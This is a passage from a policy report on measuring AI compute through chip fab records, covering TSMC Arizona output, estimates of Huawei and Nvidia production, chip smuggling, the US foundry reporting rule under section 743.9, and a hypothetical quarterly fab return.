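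That could change when advanced packaging arrives in Arizona. James (2026) reported in *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* that TSMC's latest commitment covers packaging plants as well as at least four more fabs. Amkor, a packaging firm, plans to build its own plant on a 104-acre site in Peoria, near Phoenix, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week in Review*.

### Which US fabs make AI chips

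TSMC Arizona is the only US site known to make dies for the leading accelerators in volume. Marquez (2025), in *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers*, reported in October 2025 that it was ramping up wafers for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation to which the GB300 belongs. The site's first fab uses a 4-nanometre process. The others come later:

| TSMC Arizona fab | Status in the second half of 2026 |
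|---|---|
| First | Ramping up 4-nanometre production |
| Second | Equipment due from the fourth quarter of 2026, with 3-nanometre volume production targeted for the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation |
| Fifth | Construction began on 4 December 2026, with no public production date |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the equipment dates, and *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) gives the rest of the schedule for the second and fifth fabs.

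Intel and Samsung also run or are building advanced US fabs, but the leading accelerators all use TSMC dies. Intel's Arizona fabs mainly make its own PC and server processors. TSMC makes even Intel's AI accelerator, Gaudi 3, which has sold poorly. Epoch AI notes that Intel missed a $500 million sales target for the Gaudi line in 2024 and wrote off $361 million of related inventory in 2025. Samsung agreed in 2025 to make Tesla's AI6 chip in Taylor, Texas. Tesla wants that chip for cars and robots as well as data centres, so a reporting rule would have to specify whether to count it.

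TSMC does not publish how many accelerator wafers it starts in Arizona, but a rough ceiling can be estimated. In 2020 it planned the first fab for 20,000 wafers a month. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) describes Apple's large use of the fab. If Apple's 100 million chips were all 100 mm² phone processors, with 640 to a wafer and a 91% die yield, they would need about 15,000 wafer starts a month. That would leave 5,000 a month for all other customers, or more if Apple's chips are smaller or TSMC has expanded the fab.

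At the yields in the batch above, 5,000 wafers a month make about 1.2 million accelerators a year, and 2,500 make about 600,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million in 2026, but Nvidia's newest chips are much faster, so the comparison should be in compute. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, multiples of the Nvidia H100 of 2022, which has a TPP of about 15,800. It estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents. At a TPP of 32,000 per accelerator, the Arizona fab would account for about 11% of that compute in the 5,000-wafer case and 5% in the 2,500-wafer case.

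Nvidia's output approximates the compute the United States adds in a year, because the chips the country gets from other designers roughly offset those Nvidia sells abroad. US fab records would therefore have covered perhaps 5% of new US compute in 2026, and probably not much more than 10%. They would have covered an even smaller share of the existing stock, most of which was made before Arizona began producing accelerators.

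The share may fall before it rises. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometre process that the first Arizona fab doesn't have. Until the second fab reaches volume production in late 2027, Arizona can make only Nvidia's older designs, and turning the new wafers into accelerators will take several more months. The share is low now more because of what TSMC chooses to make in Arizona than because of the fab's size. If all 20,000 planned wafers a month carried accelerator dies, they would yield about 4.8 million accelerators a year.

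### How other countries differ

Taiwan's fabs and packaging plants handle nearly all of the world's leading accelerators, so their records would give an excellent count of world output. But Taiwan exports most of these accelerators, so the records would be a poor measure of its own stock unless the export figures were equally good.

Japan and the European Union would learn almost nothing about their AI compute from wafer records at their own fabs today, so they would have to build their national figures from imports. The OECD ranks Japan among the top five economies for every chip type except advanced logic, the category that includes AI processors. Germany is adding capacity in power, analogue and older logic chips.

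Fab records would matter most in China. Export controls have pushed its AI companies towards domestic chips, and Chinese firms also package them. The OECD puts China's capacity for advanced logic at 390,000 wafers a month, against 840,000 in the United States and 1.55 million in Taiwan. These figures are in 8-inch equivalents and include every logic chip below 20 nanometres. But little data on China's output is public, so China is a good test of what outsiders can work out without the records.

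### What outsiders can estimate

Epoch AI has the most complete public estimates of the world's cumulative AI compute. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A later version of its methodology gives about 20 million, over half of it sold in 2025. Epoch estimates that the companies it doesn't cover would add less than 10%.

For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI starts from revenue, splits it among products using the companies' comments to investors, and divides each product's share by an estimated price. These prices are uncertain; the range for the GB200, an earlier Blackwell product, is $33,000 to $42,000 per chip. For Google, Epoch AI estimates how much the company pays Broadcom, which arranges the manufacturing. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a figure Amazon disclosed.

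Companies have occasionally published figures that test these methods:

| Product | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% |

The Nvidia errors (for sales outside China) are small for a method that doesn't use unit counts. Nvidia's chief executive did cite a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting dies, and each Blackwell package has two. Anyone who read the figure as a count of packages would have estimated twice Nvidia's actual output. A reporting rule could prevent this mistake by defining its units.

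Amazon is the more worrying case, because Epoch AI's estimate there started from data centres. Epoch AI used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two large sites held about a million Trainium2 chips, then scaled up by guessing those sites' share of the total. A model of this kind gave a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which includes the true figure. A Morgan Stanley forecast based on TSMC's packaging capacity was more accurate, predicting 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for 2025, the same as Epoch AI's figure after Amazon's disclosure. One good forecast isn't much evidence, but it suggests that estimates based on production capacity can be more accurate than estimates based on data centres.

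Estimating a country's compute stock requires knowing where chips went as well as who made them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an import database, launched in October 2026, that combines customs records with data on domestic production. It finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. The method uses the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, according to yam News, a Taiwanese news site. The site also reported that the US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, because many of its chips are slow. Counting chips instead of compute would therefore nearly double China's apparent share.

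Customs records miss smuggled chips. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in those two years. If each had about the computing power of one H100, they would amount to over a fifth of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents implied by a 10% share of the world total. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is somewhat higher than those of the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, though each median lies within the others' ranges.

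Storage, like smuggling, can make chips hard to track. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. Nvidia's sales figures and Hong Kong's import figures may include these H200s, but the chips do not yet add to the mainland's compute stock.

### Huawei as the test case

Huawei designs China's leading accelerators, the Ascend series, and publishes far less than Nvidia. Estimates of its 2025 production differ by a factor of four.

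| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | about 300,000 | – |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Epoch AI | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |

The agreement between the last two rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI largely adopted SemiAnalysis's figure for the 910C. Epoch AI gives a range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei's 2025 compute, much narrower than the spread in the table.

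Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, call the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. That would exclude chips made with the more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC in violation of export controls. The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two, so SemiAnalysis's figures for 2024 and 2025 together imply about 2 million dies. The stockpile could in principle have supplied all of them.

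Chinese fab records would have only partly settled the question. They would have shown how many dies came from SMIC, the foundry that makes most of China's advanced chips, and at what yield, but not the TSMC dies, which have to be added as imports. They would also have overstated the number of finished accelerators. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, nearly twice the number of accelerators that they expected Huawei to ship. The remaining dies had to wait because Huawei did not have enough HBM to package them.

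Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output depend heavily on assumptions about memory. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM and China's own production to support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million accelerators, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. The two analyses nearly agree about domestic HBM, which Epoch AI thinks will support 240,000 units. Most of the difference comes from 750,000 units of a new model, the Ascend 950PR, that appears to use slower memory instead, and from 430,000 910Cs built with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Records from the packaging plants would have helped resolve this difference far more than die counts would.

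Production also takes longer in China, so more chips are unfinished at any time. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package at SMIC, against three months for similar processes at TSMC. At a steady 1.5 million accelerators a year, an eight-month cycle would keep silicon for about a million accelerators in process. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a plan to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, but this figure can't be read directly as accelerator output either. It includes dies already in stock, and at two dies per accelerator it would mean only 800,000 finished units.

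Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, is publicly listed and disclosed in its annual report that it produced 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI subtracted small embedded chips and estimated that about 110,000 of those sold were Cambricon's main accelerator. Growth rates in the same report imply that Cambricon sold about 14,000 more chips than it made in 2024. Epoch AI attributes this gap to the embedded chips, so the production and sales totals may not cover the same products. Still, because Cambricon publishes both totals, estimates for it avoid most of the uncertainty that surrounds Huawei.

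### Gaps in commercial fab data

A government without reporting powers could buy data on fabs, as the OECD did from SEMI, an industry association, and TechInsights, a research firm. The two sources disagree about basic facts. For Samsung's foundry business, SEMI lists production processes at 3, 8, 9, 11 and 28 nanometres, while TechInsights lists 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40 and 65. Samsung's website gives a third list. SEMI records only one process size for each fab, often the smallest, so its data tend to overstate advanced capacity.

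Neither provider shows how a fab divides its wafers among different kinds of chips. The OECD had to count a fab's whole capacity under every type it can make, so a fab that can make two types and process 40,000 wafers a month appears as 40,000 under each. The OECD could not assign another 375 fabs to any type. Planned fabs are also uncertain, because companies delay or abandon projects that looked likely, as Intel did in Magdeburg, Germany.

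Companies in China have little reason to disclose their capacity, and the OECD mentions cases in which providers updated their data only after the press reported on new Chinese fabs. This is a serious weakness for arms control because the errors are largest where outside governments most want accurate figures.

Advanced logic chips are easier to count than most categories, though. The OECD found only 48 fabs in the world that can make logic chips below 20 nanometres, and 96% of them make nothing else. A reporting rule would therefore apply to few sites, and it could require each of them to report the number of wafers by product, which the commercial data lack.

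### Other places to count

Fabs are one of several points at which a government could count accelerators. The table compares the main ones.

| Counting point | Coverage | Timing | Final owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab | Dies made on the territory | About half a year before delivery | Unknown |
| Packaging plant | Accelerators assembled there, with dies from any fab | Shortly before delivery | Usually unknown |
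| HBM maker | Accelerators that use HBM | Before packaging | Unknown |
| Designer's sales | All of a designer's products, wherever made | At sale | First buyer only |
| Chip registry | Every registered accelerator | Continuous, if owners update it | Known, if owners are honest |
| Data centre | Accelerators at known sites | After installation | Operator known |

Packaging plants are arguably where chip production becomes compute. Their records list the number of dies in each accelerator and exclude dies that were never packaged. A government with large packaging plants on its territory would do better to measure the compute stock from these records than from fab records. The United States does so little packaging that it would need Taiwan's cooperation to get them.

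HBM is an attractive basis for estimates because few companies make it and it is often the scarcest part. Patel and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit on Huawei's output. They estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI also estimates how much HBM, packaging and advanced wafer production the leading designers use, which its documentation describes as a cross-check on its sales estimates. However, an upper limit is weaker than a count, since HBM can sit unused in a warehouse. A count based on HBM would also miss half of Huawei's accelerators in 2026 if Epoch AI is right about the 950PR's memory.

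Designers' sales are probably the best starting point for the United States. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are US companies, and a US rule could require figures from them for chips made in Taiwan as easily as for chips made in Arizona. Designers also know each product's TPP, which fabs may not. But many Nvidia chips go to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which resell them, and Google and Amazon mostly install their own chips rather than sell them. The rule would therefore have to cover deliveries as well as sales. It would also miss Huawei and any other foreign designer that doesn't sell in the United States.

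A count at data centres covers installed chips, so it includes imports from every source and excludes chips in warehouses. It can also show who operates the accelerators. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used this approach to track ownership and national shares. However, the count can only include data centres that someone has found. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because coverage was limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. A legal duty on operators to report would help domestically, but small sites and deliberately hidden ones would still be missing.

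A chip registry would list each accelerator by serial number, and owners would update the entry whenever they sold, moved or scrapped the hardware. It is the only one of these options that could track an accelerator for its whole life, and it would supply the retirement term directly. US policymakers are also interested in detecting smuggling through location verification, which checks where a chip is. If this worked reliably, it would make false registry entries much riskier. But a registry would require more work from owners than any other option, and smugglers would have a strong incentive to leave chips out or report them as scrapped.

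The case for fab records is strongest when they are combined with a registry. A registry lists only registered accelerators, so a government needs a separate count of production to notice any that are missing. Designers could supply that count, but they also sell the chips, whereas a foundry's die counts come from a different company. If a designer took delivery of 400,000 good dies but registered only 150,000 two-die accelerators, about 40,000 accelerators would be unaccounted for after a 5% allowance for packaging losses. The designer might simply be storing the remaining dies in a die bank.

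## Reporting duties that exist and what they miss

Foundries already send the US government quarterly reports on some of the advanced chips they sell. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added this requirement to the export regulations (15 CFR 743.9) in January 2025, after TSMC-made chips had reached Huawei, as part of a rule on what foundries must check about their customers. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted in mid-2026 that the rule remained in effect, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS issued in the same week of January 2025 but never enforced.

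Section 743.9 is the closest US law comes to requiring production reports. But BIS wrote it to monitor customers it had not vetted, and a government that counted compute from these reports would miss nearly all the accelerators that foundries make.

### What foundries report under section 743.9

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting requirements for "front-end fabricators"* (2025) applies to any foundry that makes controlled data-centre chips, or chips presumed to be controlled, for an authorized designer. This includes foundries outside the United States, so TSMC would have to report on chips from its fabs in Taiwan as well as in Arizona.

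To count as authorized, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country on one of two BIS lists of export-control partners. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The designer must also agree to give the foundry the information for the report. A designer that refuses loses the status, and with it the easiest way to show that a chip falls below the controlled level.

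Each report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, and the foundry's name and address. For each category of controlled chip, the foundry lists the designer, the product name, the model number if it knows it, and the quantity it sold to the designer that quarter. It also attaches a questionnaire of 21 yes-or-no questions about the customer, such as whether the company lacks a website, shares an address with a military facility, or is paying more than the market price. If the foundry can't explain away a "yes", it must investigate further before making the sale. The questionnaire should help expose shell companies, but it adds almost nothing to a count.

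The reporting quarters end in January, April, July and October, and the foundry has 30 days after each quarter ends to email its report to BIS. If a French start-up bought controlled chips in June 2026, the foundry had to report the sale by 30 August.

BIS chose to collect the information from foundries because only a few can make such chips, while there are far more designers and packaging firms. It expected the rule's new requests and reports to add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or about 14 minutes per submission. A foundry can probably prepare a submission that quickly because most of the figures are already in its sales ledger, but wafer and yield data would take more work.

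### Production figures are missing

The reports cover sales, so they omit wafer starts, scrap, yields and unfinished work. A die that passes its test and goes into a die bank appears in them only when the foundry sells it, which may be several quarters later.

Even the sales figure is hard to use. BIS did not specify whether "quantity" means wafers, dies or packaged chips, and a foundry may sell any of the three. Foundries don't have to name the fab that made the chips, so a reader could not separate TSMC's Arizona output from its Taiwanese output. They also don't have to report the process generation, the delivery address or the chip's TPP.

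The reporting duty is also unclear for chips whose performance is in doubt. It covers chips that are only presumed to be controlled, but the line for quantity refers to chips "classified" as controlled. If an authorized designer supplies a datasheet that puts its chip just below the limit, the datasheet overcomes the presumption, and the foundry could argue that it has nothing to report. BIS said it wanted to see how foundries verify such customers, which suggests that it wanted these chips in the reports. But if the foundry's reading is right, a designer that understated its chip's performance would avoid both the report and the licence requirement.

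### Most accelerator designers are exempt

Which customers the reports cover matters far more than which fields they contain. Foundries do not report orders from approved designers, and BIS's list of 33 approved designers includes almost every large Western company that designs accelerators, among them Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Tesla, Intel and Cerebras. The list also includes Broadcom, which arranges the manufacture of Google's chips, so orders for those chips would be exempt whether Google or Broadcom placed them.

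The designers missing from Epoch AI's data would add less than 10% to its world total, and several of them are also on the approved list. The reports therefore probably cover no more than a few per cent of the compute that foundries produce for customers outside China.

The exemption makes sense if the goal is to catch smugglers, since Nvidia is unlikely to be a front for a sanctioned company. BIS and other agencies assessed the first approved designers on criteria including their export-control record, their history of buying advanced chips and their ability to prevent diversion. BIS also reserved the right to impose reporting on approved companies that raise national security or foreign policy concerns. It could use this power against one suspect designer, but it would find it harder to justify routine reports from all 33 on that ground.

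Companies that apply to join the list must describe the advanced chips they expect to design, with performance specifications, and agree to let US officials make on-site reviews. The descriptions would help BIS match product names to TPP, which a count would need. However, applicants file this information once and update it only after a material change, and it contains no production quantities. BIS itself put the first 33 companies on the list, so it may not have the same information about them.

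The exemption could also extend beyond the list. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS to treat the wholly owned subsidiaries of approved US companies as approved, wherever they are located. If BIS agreed, foundries could leave out orders that Nvidia or AMD placed through a foreign subsidiary.

### Does a sale inside the United States count?

Sales from US fabs to US customers probably go unreported under section 743.9, even though they should be the easiest for a government to count when measuring domestic production.

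The text is ambiguous about whether foundries must report domestic sales. The duty falls on foundries "producing" controlled chips, which must report the quantity "sold", and neither passage mentions a border. But under the paragraph on timing, each report covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers during the quarter, and BIS's definitions of these terms don't include domestic sales.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) defines an export of goods as a shipment out of the United States. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another. The bureau's *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) limits an in-country transfer to a change of end use or end user "within the same foreign country", so the term does not cover a sale within Arizona. The bureau's guidance likewise places such transfers outside the United States.

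The table applies these definitions to controlled chips that a foundry sells to an authorized designer.

| Route | Legal category | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona fab to a packaging plant in Taiwan | Export | Yes |
| Taiwanese fab to a packaging plant in Malaysia | Reexport | Yes |
| Taiwanese fab to a new end user in Taiwan | In-country transfer | Yes |
| Arizona fab to a customer in Arizona | None | Probably not |

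The presumption that an advanced chip is controlled has the same limit, so it may never apply to a chip that stays in the United States.

The export-based report omits chips that stay in the US, but this matters little for now because accelerator dies made in Arizona go to Taiwan for packaging and count as exports. Exporters must also file ordinary electronic declarations for such shipments, including Nvidia's, so customs data should include some record of them. Once TSMC and Amkor open advanced packaging plants in Arizona, chips could go from blank wafer to finished accelerator without leaving the state. The report would then miss the chips that are easiest to attribute to US fabs.

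### The 2026 changes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended the authorized status to be temporary. Under the original rule, designers that met the criteria could hold it without applying until 13 April 2026. After that date, a designer would also need to have applied for approved status, and would stay authorized for only 180 days after applying. Six days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. BIS wanted to give designers more time to submit applications and itself more time to process them. It expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

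The new date matters for counting because every outcome of an application ends the reports. If BIS approves the designer, the foundry stops reporting that designer's orders. If BIS rejects the application or takes longer than 180 days, the designer loses its authorized status, and the foundry must rely on a transistor count or obtain any licence it needs. A designer that applies on 31 December 2026 would stay authorized until 29 June 2027. Unless BIS extends the date again, foundries may be reporting on only a few recent applicants by mid-2027.

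The interim final rule of November 2026 did little to fill these gaps. BIS lists part 743, which contains the foundry report, among the ten parts of the regulations it amended, but the reporting duty in its summary concerns exports of advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company with US headquarters or a US parent and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Those reports could improve the export term in a national balance, because they should show accelerators going to US-owned data centres abroad. Neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's overview mentions wafer starts, yields or reports on approved designers.

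The rule may still change which orders foundries report. Designers in the five countries and in countries of concern can no longer rely on a transistor count, a route that required no report under section 743.9 if the designer wasn't authorized. They now need approved or authorized status. The Malaysian branch of a Japanese company could qualify as authorized, and the foundry would then have to start reporting its orders. A company headquartered in Malaysia could not qualify as authorized, so either it would need approved status or the foundry would need any licence that applies. BIS would at least learn from a licence application what the chip is, how many the customer wants and where they are going.

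In another part of the rule, however, BIS formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. Designers in low-risk countries may now have less reason to seek authorized status, and without it their orders produce no reports.

BIS also requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to check whether people or companies in embargoed countries own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. These checks should make the customer names in foundry records more informative, but they add no production data. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and commenters can ask for better fab reports.

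### Surveys under the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law on the industrial base, gives the US government a broader power to compel companies to answer questions and hand over records. BIS has used it to run mandatory surveys of the chip industry. Since the power doesn't depend on exports, BIS could ask TSMC Arizona for its wafer starts, die yields and customers, including orders from both Nvidia and start-ups.

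However, BIS normally uses these surveys for individual studies, and the law that authorizes them needs repeated extensions. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records that the DPA was due to expire on 30 September 2025 and that Congress extended it only in November, to 30 January 2026. A quarterly return that relied on the survey power would have had no legal basis for more than a month that autumn. In December 2025 Congress extended the act again, to 30 September 2026. The survey power, section 705, is not among the four provisions that never expire (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so BIS needs a further extension to order a survey after September 2026.

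Congress has considered a longer-term fix in a February 2026 House bill, *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026). The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April. In *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, the Congressional Research Service says the bill would let more officials collect information, but its example is agencies' own strategies for using the DPA. No bill introduced in 2026 appears to require fabs to report their production.

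BIS also relied on the DPA in September 2024, when it proposed quarterly reports on large AI models and computing clusters. A company would have had to report any cluster that had fast enough networking and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At 16 bits, that speed equals a TPP of 1.6 billion, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. The reports would have shown who owned the largest clusters and where they were, but would have missed smaller sites and chips in storage. BIS never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

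### Subsidies, tariffs and export certificates

Subsidy contracts are another way to obtain fab data. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the Commerce Department awarded TSMC Arizona up to $6.6 billion, to be paid as the project reaches agreed milestones. The department could make production reports a condition of such awards, but it can't easily add conditions to contracts it has already signed. This approach also wouldn't cover fabs built without a subsidy.

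The CHIPS Act also shows that governments can write legal limits in terms of wafers. Companies that accept CHIPS funding agree not to substantially expand advanced chip production in China or other countries of concern for ten years. Commerce measures capacity in wafer starts and generally limits an existing advanced fab to a 5% increase. Enforcing that limit gives Commerce a reason to collect capacity figures for fabs in China, but not production figures for US fabs.

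Officials also need a capacity figure they trust for each Arizona fab in order to apply tariff rules. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan announced that Taiwanese companies building US fabs could import chips free of semiconductor tariffs in proportion to their new US capacity. The allowance is 2.5 times the planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times the new capacity after completion. Collecting the capacity figures would be a good opportunity to ask for actual wafer starts as well, because companies have a reason to overstate their capacity when their allowance depends on it.

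The same month, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, with exemptions for some uses, including US data centres. Claims for these exemptions could help count imported accelerators but would not show which fab made the dies.

A rule on exports to China deals more directly with fab production. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) agreed to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case. The exporter must certify that there is enough of the product in the United States and that making chips for China will not divert global foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users. An exporter can sign this certificate without giving BIS any wafer figures, and BIS could hardly check it without knowing how the foundry divides its wafers among products. Fab records by product code would make the certificate much easier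 to enforce.

The European Union's 2023 Chips Act gives the European Commission a narrower power. It can require chip companies to provide information on their production capacity, but only after the EU has formally declared a supply crisis. The Commission can fine a company up to €300,000 for a false answer. In normal times it relies on voluntary information, so the power could not support a regular count.

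### A specimen quarterly return

The return below is hypothetical and does not come from any law or published proposal. It assumes a US rule that applies to every fab in the United States that makes advanced logic chips, as defined in export law by node and transistor type. Unlike the duty in section 743.9, this one would apply regardless of the designer's status or whether the chips cross a border. It would also cover manufacturers that design the chips they make.

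A fab would fill in a full page for each product code whose finished package has a TPP of 4,800 or more, as stated by the designer. It would give one combined total for all other products, and separate totals for test wafers and shared prototype wafers. It would not need to fill in the full page for a designer that orders 10 wafers or fewer in a year. At 64 dies per wafer, a 70% die yield and a TPP of 16,000 per die, the chips from 10 wafers would total about 7.2 million TPP. That is below BIS's 12 million threshold for data centres serving Chinese companies.

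The entries describe one product at the hypothetical fab used earlier, which starts 10,000 wafers a month. The last column gives the existing US legal power that comes closest to compelling a fab to report each entry.

| Field | Specimen entry | Closest existing power |
|---|---|---|
| Fab and process | Arizona, 4-nanometre | DPA survey |
| Designer and product code | Company A, code 1 | Section 743.9, if the designer is authorized |
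| TPP per die | 16,000 | Application for approved status, or DPA survey |
| Dies per package | 2 | DPA survey |
| Wafers in process at start of quarter | 40,000 | DPA survey |
| Wafers started | 30,000 | DPA survey |
| Wafers scrapped | 1,500 | DPA survey |
| Wafers finished | 28,500 | DPA survey |
| Wafers in process at end of quarter | 40,000 | DPA survey |
| Dies tested | 1,824,000 | DPA survey |
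| Working dies, full grade | 893,760 | DPA survey |
| Working dies, lower grade | 383,040 | DPA survey |
| Dies in stock at start of quarter | 60,000 | DPA survey |
| Dies shipped to packaging plant in Taiwan | 1,150,000 | Export declaration; section 743.9, if the designer is authorized |
| Dies shipped to packaging plant in Arizona | 100,000 | DPA survey |
| Dies in stock at end of quarter | 86,800 | DPA survey |

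The designer would supply the total processing performance (TPP) and the number of dies per package. The fab would use its test maps to count dies, even when it ships whole wafers. If the product had more than two grades, each grade would get its own line.

Most of the return could be filed quarterly, with a 30-day deadline like the one in section 743.9, but wafer starts need a faster schedule. If a fab starts a wafer on 1 January and files its quarterly return on 30 April, 17 of the 23 to 32 weeks needed to make an accelerator have passed, and the government might get only six weeks' notice. If the fab instead emailed its wafer starts for each month within 10 days, the government would get at least 17 weeks' notice. The monthly email would need only one number per product code.

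Fabs will make mistakes, and some figures will change after packaging. A fab that finds an error would file a corrected return within 30 days, with a short reason, and the government would keep both versions. Designers would correct the number of dies per package in the same way. The rule should not punish companies for corrections they make before an official asks, because a penalty would give them a reason to leave small errors in place. Once a year, a senior officer would sign a statement that the four returns agree with the company's production records.

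The penalties would have to be large enough to matter to a company that sells billions of dollars' worth of chips. A wilful failure to answer a DPA survey carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is less than a third of Epoch AI's lowest price estimate for a single GB200. Export law is a better model for false returns. Its civil penalty is the greater of about $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For late returns, a daily fine would probably be enough.

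BIS could require part of this return without Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes it to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so it could probably extend section 743.9 to the exports of approved designers and add fields for the fab, the unit and the delivery address. It might also argue that it needs wafer starts and yields to verify those reports, because the Act allows other actions necessary to carry it out. That argument is weaker for chips that never leave the country, such as the 100,000 dies in the specimen that go to a packaging plant in Arizona. For those chips, the DPA is the only one of these powers that clearly applies to every fab, and it applies only while Congress keeps it in force, so a permanent quarterly return would probably need a new statute.

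## Commercial confidentiality and ways to protect it

A return like the specimen would give officials figures that chip companies keep from rivals, customers and investors. When the US government asked for similar data in 2021 and 2023, the companies objected strongly but then cooperated, though in 2021 they withheld their customers' names. US law protects such figures fairly well while they stay inside the government, but much less well once officials publish a total or share the figures with another country.

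### What each figure gives away

| Figure | What it reveals | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Die yield | Cost per working die and maturity of the process | Rival foundries, customers negotiating prices |
| Wafer starts by customer | Size and timing of coming products, market share | Rival designers |
| Dies in stock | Weak demand or a coming launch | Rival designers, investors |
| Shipments by date | Sales that the company has not yet announced | Investors |

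Yield is the most sensitive of these. Korea Daily's *CHIPS Act money may not be worth the trouble* calls it a key indicator of a chipmaker's capabilities, and Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) says it determines whether a company can cover the cost of a plant. If a finished wafer costs $20,000 and has room for 64 dies, each working die costs $625 at a 50% yield and $446 at 70%. Even the news Fortune reported, which only compared Arizona's yield with Taiwan's, came from someone who had listened to a TSMC executive on a webinar.

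A customer usually knows the yield of its own chips because it sees the test results, and that figure is enough to estimate the yield of other customers' chips from the same line. For example, if 70% of 800 mm² dies have no defects, the Poisson formula gives a density of about 0.045 defects per square centimetre, so a 100 mm² phone processor should have a yield of about 96%.

A government that collects wafer counts for early notice and die counts for accuracy will also learn the yield, even if the return leaves it out. The specimen fab obtained 1,276,800 working dies from 28,500 finished wafers, or 44.8 per wafer. Anyone who knows that a wafer has room for 64 dies can calculate that the yield is 70%.

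Wafer starts broken down by customer reveal a chip designer's plans about half a year before the accelerators exist. A rival that saw a designer double its starts in January could cut prices or bring forward its own product before the summer. Investors would value the same figures. Companies listed in Taiwan publish their sales every month, according to EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012), but an advanced wafer takes months to finish, so someone with each month's starts could often predict sales months before TSMC announced them.

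### The 2021 request for supply-chain data

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chip companies to fill in a questionnaire, published in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021). Commerce asked chipmakers which types of integrated circuit they made, with process generations and annual sales since 2019. For the products with the largest order backlogs, it asked for the past month's sales, where the products were fabricated and packaged, and the top three customers with each one's share of sales. It also asked about stocks of finished and unfinished goods and lead times for each phase of production, but not about yields or wafer starts.

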